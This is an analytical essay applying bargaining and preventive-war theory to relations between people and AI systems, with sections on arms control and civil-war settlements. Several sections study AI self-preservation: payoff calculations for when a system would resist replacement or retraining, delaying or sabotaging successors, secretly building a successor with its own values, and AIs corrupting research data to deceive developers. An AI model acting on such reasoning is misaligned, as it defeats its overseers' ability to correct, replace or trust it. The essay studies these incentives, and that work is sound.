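Goldstein argues that shifting power could lead to war between people and AI systems. He expects some AI systems to have goals that conflict with people's, and he expects their chance of winning a war to rise over time. A system might agree today to leave people most of the world's resources, but it would gain by reopening the deal once it was stronger, and nobody could hold it to its promise. People can foresee this, so they have a reason to attack while they would still probably win. The system can foresee that too, so it might attack first.

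Goldstein's argument depends mostly on the claim that AI's chance of winning will keep rising. He points out that language models improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power, that some abilities appear suddenly, and that AI systems may increasingly improve themselves. None of this shows how much better AI would become at fighting. Goldstein accepts that there is no obvious way to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. He sees this as another danger, because the two sides could easily disagree about who would win.

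Goldstein limits the argument to AI of roughly human-level power, which he describes as a wide middle range. A reader of his online introduction disputed that the range is wide. If AI passes through it in a year, people and AI systems would have only that year to bargain as rough equals.

### A cap on AI's growth

People own the chips that AI systems run on and pay for their training, whereas Germany had no such control over Russia's railway building. The declining side is therefore building up its own rival and could stop without attacking anyone. Goldstein's main remedy is to limit how fast AI capabilities grow and to prevent AI systems from improving AI. People's control over chips and training makes this look easier than most arms limits. But that control is divided among competing companies and governments, and any one of them that slows down alone falls behind the others.

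AI systems might also resist a cap, since greater ability would help them achieve almost any aim. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even limited self-improvement shifts power to some extent. That seems too pessimistic, since Chadefaux's model suggests that a rising side can keep the peace by giving up only part of its growth. In the earlier example, a cap could let AI raise its chance of winning from 30 to 60 per cent without giving people a reason to attack. But both sides would have to measure AI's strength fairly accurately, and a sudden jump could take a system past the cap before anyone noticed.

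An off-switch shifts power from an AI system to people. A system that accepted one would then have to rely on people not to use it. Finland had a similar reason to refuse Stalin the islands he wanted in 1939, since giving them up would have left it weaker against any later demands.

### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein also thinks that a war between people and AI would be hard to contain. Enemies often limit a war without negotiating, by stopping at a line both recognise, such as a coastline or the use of nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called such lines focal points. They work best when each side has something similar to lose. For example, an army may spare the enemy's cities because it wants its own spared.

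AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and biological weapons wouldn't hurt them. Their data centres may stand inside human cities, so people might not be able to attack the systems without killing other people. In Goldstein's illustration, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. So restraint makes sense for a side only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint too.

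His remedies would create the missing similarities. People could give AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publish a list that matched each human city to a cluster of computers. These measures might help once a war had begun, but they do little to remove the reason for starting one. A territory would also make AI stronger, and losing a data centre might matter less to a system with copies elsewhere than losing a city would to people.

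### A system that expects to be replaced

AI systems in general may be gaining on people while any particular system is running out of time. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the incentives of the company that owns the system. If only 40 per cent of a system's goals overlap with the company's, the company would rather have a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The law lets it delete or retrain the old system whenever it likes. A system that foresees this is a declining actor with a deadline, and it has a preventive motive even if the next generation of AI will be far stronger. (Its motive to stop that generation from being built is a separate matter.)

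An AI system has less reason to resist replacement the more its replacement would achieve what it wants. Suppose complete control would be worth 100 to the system, and a fight would reduce the value of either outcome by a fifth. If the replacement would pursue none of the system's aims, accepting replacement is worth nothing, so any chance of winning makes resistance worthwhile. If the replacement would achieve 40 per cent of what the system wants, accepting is worth 40, while resisting is worth 80 if the system wins and 32 if it loses. It should then resist only if its chance of winning is better than one in six. If the replacement would achieve 80 per cent, the system gains nothing by resisting even if it is certain to win, because accepting and winning are both worth 80.

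Peace can be the better choice even when AI systems don't completely share their developers' aims. This is a serious objection to treating conflict as the default. But developers may be unable to tell whether a system's aims are close enough to their own for peace to be the better choice, because a system with very different aims would have a reason to hide them.

Salib and Goldstein point out that threatening a system that already expects deletion achieves little, because it has nothing left to lose. Offering it something could work better, and a weak system might settle for a small share. If the system in the example has a 5 per cent chance of winning and expects nothing from its replacement, resistance is worth only 4 to it. A guaranteed 5 would be better for the system and leave people with 95. Such a guarantee is hard to make, because a deleted system can't object if people break their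 promise.

### Property and contracts

Salib and Goldstein propose to solve this by giving AI systems the legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which an attack means any attempt to permanently disempower the other side. Attacks by people include shutting an AI system down or retraining it.

| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
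| AI attacks | Each gets 1,000 | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI gets 0, people get 5,000 | Each gets 3,000 |

A legal right not to be deleted would work by taking something from people and giving it to AI, so people would be tempted to withdraw it, particularly if they expected AI to grow stronger. The arrangement is also fragile, because no transfer could satisfy both sides if attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000.

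A contract in which each side promises not to attack wouldn't work either, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely on small contracts instead. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

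This calculation gives a trade in ten years the same value as one today. With enough discounting of the future, no number of trades adds up to 5,000, though Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed. To reach that total, each trade has to be worth more than 99.94 per cent as much as the one before it. If the two sides trade daily, they need to value next year at about 80 per cent of this year, which seems reasonable, but if they trade monthly, the figure rises to more than 99 per cent. The proposal therefore works best if trade is frequent or very valuable.

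Even then, each side should attack if it is sure the other will. If all future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early, partly to give AI systems a reason to trust people before those systems are strong enough to attack.

### Whether trade survives a large power shift

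Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids the danger of preventive war because it makes both sides richer. Trade does help, since war would destroy it too. How much it helps depends on what people expect AI to become.

In the earlier example, war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and one side's chance of winning rises from 30 to 70 per cent. If AI is that side and there is no trade, people attack. Now suppose trade adds to the prize in every year of peace, and war would end the trade whoever won. The table shows how much trade would have to add to prevent an attack, if AI leaves people everything it couldn't take by force.

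| What people expect from next year | What trade must add |
|---|---|
| AI has a 70% chance of winning, and war is as destructive as it is now | 6.4% of the prize every year |
| AI is certain to win at no cost, but still gains from trade with people | 46% of the prize every year |
| AI is certain to win at no cost, and no longer gains from trade | 460% of the prize in the one year before the shift |

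A modest amount of trade can offset a large shift in power as long as AI still has something to lose by fighting, but trade can do almost nothing to offset a shift that leaves people unable to fight back and of no use to AI.

Salib and Goldstein think people could stay useful for a long time, even if AI became better at every task. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even though she could do them herself in half an hour, because she could earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI system that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers. But the argument depends on what the system is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a system short of energy might do better to take people's energy than to trade with them.

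They also accept that AI could use its new wealth to become strong enough to do without people. To prevent this, they would forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and deny them the right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. The proposal therefore needs something very like Goldstein's cap. Trade doesn't replace a cap, though it might make one easier to enforce, because a system with property can be fined.

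Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would at worst delay a war that would otherwise happen at once. This conclusion follows from their prisoner's dilemma, but people have less reason to accept it if many AI systems share enough human aims to stay peaceful without rights. A delay could also leave people much worse off if they would have won the earlier war.

Evidence from human trade is mildly encouraging. In one randomised trial that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But German generals still worried about Russian railways, even though Germany was Russia's largest trading partner in 1914.

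### Whether AI systems would bargain as states do

Another reader of Goldstein's introduction objected that neither the AI systems nor the humans are likely to form a single party. Goldstein describes how AI systems might learn to act together, first through strikes against the companies that use them and later through shared funds, police forces and taxes. He adds that poorly coordinated systems could still fight something like a guerrilla war. Salib and Goldstein suggest that millions of copies of one system with identical goals might behave as a single actor.

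That is plausible for copies, but it doesn't settle who could make a deal. If several different systems exist, none can promise that the others will keep the peace. The division could also help people, since a system content with its contracts might warn them about one that wasn't. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with varied designs to make it harder for them to combine.

AI systems may also care about the future less than states do, or in a different way. A system that wants only to finish its current task has no reason to fight over next year's balance of power, but it also has no reason to value next year's trade, so the Salib and Goldstein proposal would give it little. Systems with long-term aims are the most likely to have a motive for preventive attack, and they are also the ones that a credible long-term deal could satisfy.

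Today's language models respond to offers and promises, at least in games. A third reader compared AI to a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with, and the comparison could hold for some future system.

### Experiments with language models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closest to testing how language models behave when power is shifting. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In some games, one state was a rising power and the other a declining one. In all of these games, Payne found reasoning about acting before the balance shifted.

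This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the models may have been repeating their instructions. One model wrote that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". The other scenarios are also a poor comparison, because they differed in much more than the balance of power.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and won none of them. In games with a deadline, it became willing to use nuclear weapons and won 75 per cent. A deadline gives a player more to lose by waiting, though it isn't a power shift. A model that seems peaceful when it has plenty of time may therefore behave differently when it is about to lose its chance to act.

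*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a simpler game. In each period, two models each chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best outcome for a model was attacking an opponent that did nothing, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Four models played 80 games of each version.

| Version | Games that ended in war |
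|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of periods | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Players know there are exactly ten periods | 100% |
| Players can send each other messages | 42.5% |

The game's payoffs never changed, so it doesn't test preventive war. It is relevant to the trade proposal, though, which relies on neither side knowing when the last trade will be. Claude Sonnet never attacked in the basic version, but when the end was known, every game it played ended in war. A system that knows when its developer will retire it could be in a similar position. The messages are more encouraging, since they reduced war even though they weren't binding.

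*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nuclear weapons to only one of two fictional nations, but that imbalance is fixed, and the experiment varies only the language of the prompt.

None of these experiments changes the size of a power shift while keeping everything else the same. The models also played states or abstract agents and had nothing of their own at stake. A better test would give them the two-stage game that students played in Nanjing, varying the size of the shift and whether players can make binding promises. Some models could play the declining side as an AI system about to be retrained, to see whether that made them more likely to fight.

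## Why an AI system might try to stop rivals and successors from being built

An AI system that gets on well enough with people could still lose out to a newer AI system. The newer system might be a rival that someone else builds and that would compete with the existing one for resources or influence. Or it might be a successor that the existing system or its developers build to replace or improve on it. In both cases the existing system is the declining actor, and it may be able to act before the newer one exists. Israel was in a similar position in 1981, when Iraq's Osirak reactor was not yet running, but an AI system, unlike Israel, may also be helping to build what threatens it.

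The argument that such a system would try to stop the newcomer has four premises:

1. The system cares about future outcomes, beyond its current task.
2. The newcomer would have different aims and more power.
3. The system could not rely on any promise by the newcomer.
4. The system can influence whether anyone builds the newcomer, or when.

If all four hold, the system expects to get less of what it wants once the newcomer is running. Here, "caring" and "wanting" mean only that the system acts as if it had these aims, whether or not it has feelings.

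### Keeping the same goals

The argument starts from what researchers call goal preservation. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) claimed that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would protect its goals from change, because it would judge a proposed change by the goals it has now. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined a system that loves books and could be altered into one that burns them. The system refuses the change because it foresees the burning, even though it would be content once altered.

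Omohundro also expected AI systems to want to improve themselves, since a better algorithm helps with everything they do later. A mistake that changed their goals would do lasting damage, so he expected them to study themselves carefully before making changes. He thought they would generally preserve their goals, with a few exceptions. For example, a system might give itself a desire for revenge to make its threats credible.

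The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a project with a decisive strategic advantage could suppress its competitors and become the only power that mattered. The United States did not use its atomic monopoly this way, but Bostrom thought an AI system might have fewer of the doubts and internal divisions that hold governments back. A system with a smaller lead that tried to suppress its rivals might provoke them.

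The law professor Peter Salib applied the argument to successors in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that an improved system might not have the same aim as the original. This is an objection to the usual view, given in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will.

Suppose developers reward a system for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal. The system then trains a more capable successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting instead. The developers get more paper clips, but the first system gets less of the bending it values.

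Salib describes a similar case from a real experiment, in which researchers rewarded an AI system for opening chests in a game where keys were scarce. When they later gave it more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Salib concludes that AI systems would find it about as hard to align a successor as people do, because a system's learned aims are spread across billions of numbers that neither people nor the system can interpret.

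### Whether the premises hold

Today's systems may not care much about the future. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that self-preserving behaviour can be a side effect of pursuing a goal, and notes that researchers often provoked it by removing every acceptable alternative. Training can also produce this behaviour more directly. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a model trained to treat its continued operation as worth preserving also did so in new situations. As a university's help-desk assistant, it repeatedly recommended that the university keep it available.

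*Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes building systems that place no value on their own continuation, which would leave them no self-interested reason to resist shutdown. They could still object to some successors, as the metal-bending system might object to one that casts metal instead. A system that values its goals could also accept being replaced by a more capable successor with the same goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* derives self-preservation from the assumption that the system is probably the best entity to achieve its goals, and such a successor would make that assumption false.

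A successor or rival will usually be more powerful than the existing system, since that is why people build it. It is less certain to have different aims. Developers often replace a system because they want to change how it behaves, and a rival has different owners. But if both systems learned from much the same text and their developers trained them to be helpful, their aims might overlap a great deal.

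Promises are even less useful between an AI system and one that hasn't been built yet than they are between states. Russia could at least have made Germany an offer in 1914, but an unbuilt system can't offer anything. The present system would have to deal with the developers instead. They could promise to preserve it or to consult it about its successor, but they might not be able to keep that promise if the successor became more powerful than they were.

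AI systems already have some influence over their successors because they do a large share of the research. But the opportunity to interfere doesn't by itself make interfering worthwhile. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI system's decision to start a conflict depends on what it expects from cooperation as well as its chance of winning. If people check a system's work closely and it does fairly well by cooperating, it has little reason to sabotage its successor.

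An AI system might prefer to shape its successor rather than stop it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question in which a model must choose between building a successor that follows the official specification and secretly building one that follows the model's own values. A system that succeeded in secretly building a successor with its own values would gain a powerful ally, so helping to build a successor may be as dangerous to people as obstructing one.

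### Solving the problem, or copying itself

One objection to Salib is that an AI system might solve its alignment problem and then improve itself safely. He replies that understanding the danger of a misaligned successor seems easiest, since most people can do it, while improving AI beyond the state of the art is harder and aligning the result is harder still. AI systems should therefore reach a stage at which they could improve themselves but would rather not, because they could not yet align the result. If alignment turned out to be easier than he expects, people would probably solve it soon too.

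That last step seems doubtful. A system that only wants to bend metal might be able to pass on its aim much more easily than people can pass on theirs. Some improvements, such as running the same system on faster chips, may also barely change its aims. Salib accepts that this is fairly low in risk, but says it might require building a chip factory, which people would notice. A system could presumably rent chips instead.

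Small errors could still add up. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that imperfect optimisation can make an agent's alignment deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself, while limited knowledge does not. *SAHOO* (2026) combines several signals to detect this kind of drift. Better detection tools would help people, but would also remove one of an AI system's reasons to be cautious about modifying itself.

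Salib predicted that progress would level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". It hasn't, and AI systems now help to build their successors. This suggests that present systems lack either the motive or the means to hold progress back. It doesn't refute his account of AI systems' incentives, because people still decide whether to build the next model.

Another reply is that a system could expand by copying itself, since an exact copy has the same aims. Omohundro expected even a chess-playing robot to break into other machines and copy itself. Salib thinks whether a system would want copies depends on whether its aims refer to itself. If a system wants to maximise the metal that *it* bends, a copy is a competitor. He expects such aims to be the default, because training usually rewards a system only for what it does. But a language model rewarded for completing a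 task might learn to want the task done, whoever does it.

### Falling behind by holding back

A system that improves itself may overtake one that declines to. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses a simple game to show when this matters. The players are meant to be companies or countries, but they could be AI systems. A player that goes ahead with self-improvement gains 1, but creates an expected loss of r for both players.

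If the risks add up and r is 0.75, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both players go ahead even though each ends up with a payoff of −0.5. If r is 1.5, neither player should go ahead, whatever the other does.

If the danger is the same whether one player goes ahead or both do, an r of 1.5 instead produces a trust dilemma, because a player who holds back alone still faces the whole danger. Holding back is then better if the chance that the other player also holds back is more than 1/r, which is two in three when r is 1.5 but only one in ten when r is 10. Fear of being outpaced is therefore a weaker reason to go ahead when the danger is very large, provided that both players recognise the danger.

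Salib thinks AI systems could coordinate on restraint more easily than people, partly because only a few of them might be capable of self-improvement. They might then work together to hold back human research as well, by corrupting data or producing misleading results. Salib suggests that this could save people from building a dangerous superintelligence, but the AI systems would be deceiving their developers about research of great importance.

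### Wanting what the developers want

An AI system that defers to its developers' decisions would not object if they chose to replace it. But a system that shares its developers' goals without deferring to them might still decide that they were making a mistake, and try to protect those goals from a badly designed successor.

Sharing its developers' aims could even strengthen an AI system's motive to stop a rival. If the developers fear a careless competitor, the system has the same reason to fear it. Acting on that fear without asking the developers would be a problem for the competitor, and perhaps for everyone else.

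### Help now or wait a year

Suppose a system's developers ask it to help build a successor that has an 80 per cent chance of sharing its aims. If the system values a successor at 100 when it shares those aims and at 0 when it doesn't, helping now has an expected value of 80.

The system could instead delay the project for a year to work on alignment, which would raise the chance to 95 per cent. During that year, however, it could end up with nothing if someone else built a powerful system with different aims, or if the developers discovered the delay and replaced the system with one that didn't share its aims.

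| Chance of losing everything during the delay | Value of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | Delay |
| 10% | 86 | Delay |
| 20% | 76 | Help now |
| 40% | 57 | Help now |

Delay is better if the chance of losing everything is below about 16 per cent. If a year's work would raise the chance of success only to 85 per cent, the limit falls to about 6 per cent. Close monitoring and a fast race both make the system more likely to help, although a fast race is dangerous for other reasons.

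The system might also try to block successors permanently, but this makes sense only if it could achieve more than 80 by itself. A system that already gets most of what it wants is therefore the most likely to prefer a permanent block, while one that could achieve only 30 should allow a successor even at odds much worse than 80 per cent.

As with resistance to replacement, the system has less to gain from obstruction if its aims overlap with the newcomer's. Suppose even a failed successor, or any other newcomer, would achieve 80 per cent of what the system wants. Helping now is then worth 96 and a risk-free delay is worth 99. The gain from delay falls from 15 to 3, so a small penalty for obstruction would outweigh it.

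The system should also consider what its successor will build. If every generation has the same 80 per cent chance of passing on its aims, the original aims have a 51 per cent chance of surviving three generations and an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten. But a successor that shared the system's aims would have the same reason to be careful, and might be better at alignment.

### How current models behave

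Anthropic's 2026 documents give little sign that its models try to prevent their own replacement. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model accepted further training, and it accepted retirement if the company preserved its weights, the numbers that make up the model. It objected to covert changes to its values and to the deletion of its weights when preserving them was feasible. The *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 reports very low levels of unprompted self-preservation.

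The same document includes findings from the UK's AI Security Institute on how models behave when working on AI safety research, which could affect later systems. Mythos 5 did not undermine the research unprompted, but it was more likely than earlier models to continue undermining it when the work already appeared compromised. The institute cautions that models may never encounter that situation in real use.

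Mythos 5.1's acceptance of retirement is weak evidence about what it would do. The model often says that it may answer positively only because of its training. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, also seems to notice many tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment very unlikely, but lists undetected awareness of tests among the limits of that judgement.

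Developers can also make a model less useful for building other AI systems, and this may look like the model's own resistance. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) discusses users' claims that Claude silently sabotages their machine-learning projects. Anthropic had deliberately limited the newest model's gains in some AI research skills. It had also placed hidden restrictions on an earlier model's use for such work, but withdrew them after criticism. If developers hide such restrictions, outsiders will find it much harder to recognise a system that is really trying to hold back its rivals.

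## Remedies from civil-war settlements and arms control

Under Powell's condition for war, the declining side attacks because the rising side will soon be much stronger and can't commit to being generous. An agreement prevents the attack only if it changes part of that condition. It could make the shift in power smaller or slower, make the rising side lose more by breaking its promise, or immediately give the declining side something the rising side can't take back. A promise alone doesn't do any of these things. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, but accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

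### Why rebels refuse to disarm

*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) reports that between 1940 and 1990, about 55 per cent of wars between states ended in a negotiated settlement, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did. Hatred doesn't seem to explain the difference, since ethnic civil wars were no harder to settle than others. Refusal to talk doesn't seem to fully explain it either, since the two sides held formal negotiations in 17 of the 41 civil wars and at least drafted a ceasefire in all but one of those.

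Walter argues that states keep their armies after fighting each other, whereas a country that has ended a civil war can have only one. The rebels must therefore give up their weapons while their old enemies still run most of the government. Disarming makes them the declining side, so the peace agreement itself causes the shift in power.

Suppose a government and a rebel group are fighting over a stake worth 100, and each side will lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The rebels have a 40 per cent chance of winning, so fighting is worth 30 to them. The government offers them 40, but could take everything once they had disarmed. The rebels should accept only if they think the government is more than 75 per cent likely to keep its word. If a broken deal would also mean a massacre, which the rebels count as a loss of 200, that threshold rises to about 96 per cent. Walter likewise thinks a disarmament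 plan that was 95 per cent safe could look too dangerous to the people who had to carry it out.

If rebels disarm in stages, they still eventually become too weak to defend themselves, and the government only has to wait until then. Partition would let both sides keep their armies, but governments rarely agree to it. Only one of the seven separatist wars ended in a settlement, and in that war the rebels accepted a federation rather than partition.

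### Outside guarantees

A third-party guarantee is a promise by an outside power to punish whichever side breaks an agreement. It reduces what A can gain by using its new strength. In the earlier example, A's chance of winning rises from 30 to 70 per cent, war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and B attacks. A penalty equal to about 70 per cent of one year's prize would keep the peace if A were certain to suffer it. If A thought the guarantor had an even chance of acting, the penalty would have to be twice as large.

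Walter's results are striking:

| | Civil wars | Successful settlements |
|---|---|---|
| With an outside guarantee | 6 | 6 |
| Without one | 35 | 2 |

The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit her explanation. Bands of armed peasants did much of the fighting in Colombia, and Yemen's royalists had to negotiate with tribal leaders for men before each large operation. Neither country had organised rival armies to disband, so neither went through the dangerous period.

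According to Walter, a guarantor needs its own reason to care about the agreement, enough force to punish a violation, and some way to show that it will act. It doesn't have to be neutral. In 1979 Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops to Zimbabwe and to station some of them with the guerrillas at their assembly points. The guerrilla leader Robert Mugabe later called this "really vital", because it kept the Rhodesian army from attacking them. A guarantor also has to stay. In Laos and Vietnam, outside forces withdrew after the agreements and the fighting resumed.

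### Whether guarantors choose the easy cases

Outside powers might offer guarantees only where peace was already likely. To test this, Walter looked separately at the 17 wars in which the two sides negotiated. All six with a guarantee ended in a settlement, compared with two of the other eleven. The only other factor that predicted success was a military stalemate, perhaps because neither side then expects a surprise attack to work.

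She also examined cases in which outsiders did not provide the expected guarantees. In Uganda in 1985, the two sides had agreed how to share the army and the government, but Britain and Canada declined to join the planned peacekeeping force, and nobody carried out the agreement. In Chad in 1979, a promised African force did not arrive on time, and the new government soon collapsed.

These cases are less convincing than the first test. Britain and Canada may have stayed away from Uganda because they expected the agreement to fail. Chad seems to be counted as having no guarantee because the promised force didn't arrive, and counting cases this way makes guarantees look more reliable than they are. Rebels have to decide whether to disarm before they know if the outside power will keep its promise.

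In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, Fortna (2004) found that peace lasts longer when peacekeepers are present with both sides' consent, after allowing for where they go. She also found that these peacekeepers tend to go to the more difficult cases. If so, a simple comparison would underestimate how much they help. In a separate study of wars between states, Fortna found a similar benefit, partly because peacekeepers make surprise attacks harder.

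*Why Peace endures* (Caplan, 2017), a more cautious study of 205 periods of peace since 1990, found little evidence that UN peacekeeping helped peace last in general, though it did seem to help where it supported a negotiated settlement. An agreement and an outside presence probably work best together.

It's less clear that the outsiders must be ready to fight. Walter thinks unarmed observers achieve little, but *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether guarantees have to be forceful. El Salvador's rebels disarmed in 1992, watched by UN observers who could not have stopped the army from attacking them.

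### Power-sharing and its limits

Power-sharing reduces the shift in power because the weaker side keeps some means of protecting itself. Under Sudan's 1972 agreement, southerners made up half of the army's southern command, and the south got its own regional government. The outside guarantee was little more than a promise from the Ethiopian emperor. In Lebanon in 1958, 14,000 American troops backed the agreement, although its political terms were much less extensive.

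In *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), Hartzell and Hoddie studied 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. Peace was more likely to last when an agreement included more of four kinds of power-sharing (political, territorial, military and economic). Their *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (2003) examined 16 agreements to share or divide military power, and found better prospects for peace where the parties had fully implemented those provisions.

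This may partly reflect which governments sign such agreements, since a government that intends to keep the peace has less reason to refuse. Pospieszna and Schneider (2013), in *The Illusion of “Peace through Power-sharing”*, find that power-sharing rules don't prevent renewed conflict, and that how a war ended has more influence on which arrangements follow. Sudan's agreement also lasted only until 1983, when the president abolished the southern government and civil war resumed.

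Some wars may have no credible settlement. *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?* (Fearon 2004) examined 128 civil wars since 1945, a quarter of which lasted at least 12 years. In his model, a temporarily weak government offers a region autonomy, but the rebels expect it to take the autonomy back when it recovers, so they keep fighting even though both sides would prefer the deal. The problem is worse when the government faces lasting pressure to settle its own people in the region, which gives it an obvious reason to break its promise, or when the rebels can sell diamonds or drugs, which makes continued fighting more bearable.

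The same thing could happen in an AI race if a chip shortage put China behind for two years. The United States might doubt that China would keep to any limits it accepted during the shortage, because China would have more to gain by breaking them once it had enough chips. An agreement would have to remain worthwhile for China after it recovered. Power-sharing would help only if both countries had a lasting role in controlling the most advanced systems, perhaps through a joint laboratory that neither could run alone. Seats on an advisory board would help much less, because a country could ignore the board as soon as it had the stronger system.

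### Inspections that help an attacker

Arms control limits the shift in power directly, but each side needs to know that the other is complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask a question like Fearon's: why rivals don't avoid the expense of arming by agreeing to keep the same relative strength with fewer weapons. A country could address fears of secret cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, but Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating may also learn how to attack the country.

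In the earlier example of secret arming, A does better not to arm if B would detect a programme more than half the time. B gets 70 from peace and 50 from attacking. Suppose that inspections also help B plan an attack, and that every 10 percentage points of detection add 2 to B's payoff from attacking. At 50 per cent detection, attacking is worth 60, so B still prefers peace. But if every 10 points add 5, attacking is worth 75, and any inspections strict enough to stop A from arming would give B a reason to attack. A could offer B more than 70 to keep the peace, but then A would gain more by arming.

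Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors after it had given up its weapons programmes. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. This adds an important point to Debs and Monteiro's account of the 2003 war, which is that uncertainty about Iraq's weapons persisted partly because the United States couldn't promise to use inspections only to look for weapons.

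Better-designed inspections can sometimes verify compliance without exposing military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting any Soviet missile facility at any time, but later realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors to have the same access to its own factories. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type, without revealing how the permitted missiles worked.

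Dodge (2026) is harsher in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, arguing that over the past century the United States repeatedly expected its rivals to honour agreements and ended up at a disadvantage. This is a good argument against relying on a rival's good faith, but a weaker one against limits that each side can check for itself.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty gave Japan less reason to fear that waiting would leave it weaker, because it limited American naval growth. The United States had enough industry to outbuild every other navy, but it accepted equality with Britain in battleships. Japan accepted 60 per cent of the American total. The United States and Britain also agreed not to strengthen many of their bases in the western Pacific, which made Japan safer near home than the ratio suggests.

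Nobody guaranteed this agreement, and it didn't provide for inspections. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that were hard to hide, so each government expected to hear of a violation in time to respond. Coe and Vaynman contrast this agreement with the failure to limit armies and air forces. Civilian factories could quickly start making military aircraft, so verification would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they might have revealed how small its stocks of war material were.

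The limits held for more than a decade. In 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty, largely because it resented its lower ratio. By leaving, Japan lost its best protection against American shipbuilding, which its planners had come to fear by 1941. The treaty had made the balance of power more stable, but it gave Japan's later leaders no reason to value that stability.

### AI in the dead zone

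In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is especially hard to limit because its military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart. Armies and businesses use similar systems for many purposes. An inspector looking for a forbidden military use might need to see a country's algorithms, training data and plans, which would expose military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control. They don't think an AI version of the IAEA would work, because inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's other forces, whereas AI is becoming part of nearly all of them.

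Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be an exception because it would be separate from civilian AI. Even so, an inspector would probably see many commercial secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel". Its members would make military AI recognisable, for example by digitally watermarking it or running it on separate hardware, and would supply it only to countries that did the same. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from markets. American chemical companies had a similar reason to take part in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because staying outside could have cost them $600 million a year.

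A cartel would mainly help each side learn about the other's weapons. It would do less about a system that greatly speeds up AI research, because such a system could shift power without carrying a military watermark. Vaynman and Volpe also say their proposal depends on the first state to reach AGI not gaining a massive advantage, and on nobody being able to keep a secret lead for long. The cartel is therefore most likely to work where the motive for preventive attack is weakest.

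### Counting chips and checking their work

Advanced chips are the part of AI most like battleships, because few factories can make them and a large collection of them needs buildings and electricity that outsiders can often see. Compute accounting means tracking how many chips each party has and how much computing it uses to train AI systems.

Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips 100 days to train. A country that had hidden 5,000 chips would need 2,000 days, or more than five years. But if better methods cut the computing required by two-thirds each year, the country could wait two years and then train the system in about 220 days. The count of chips would therefore have to become stricter over time.

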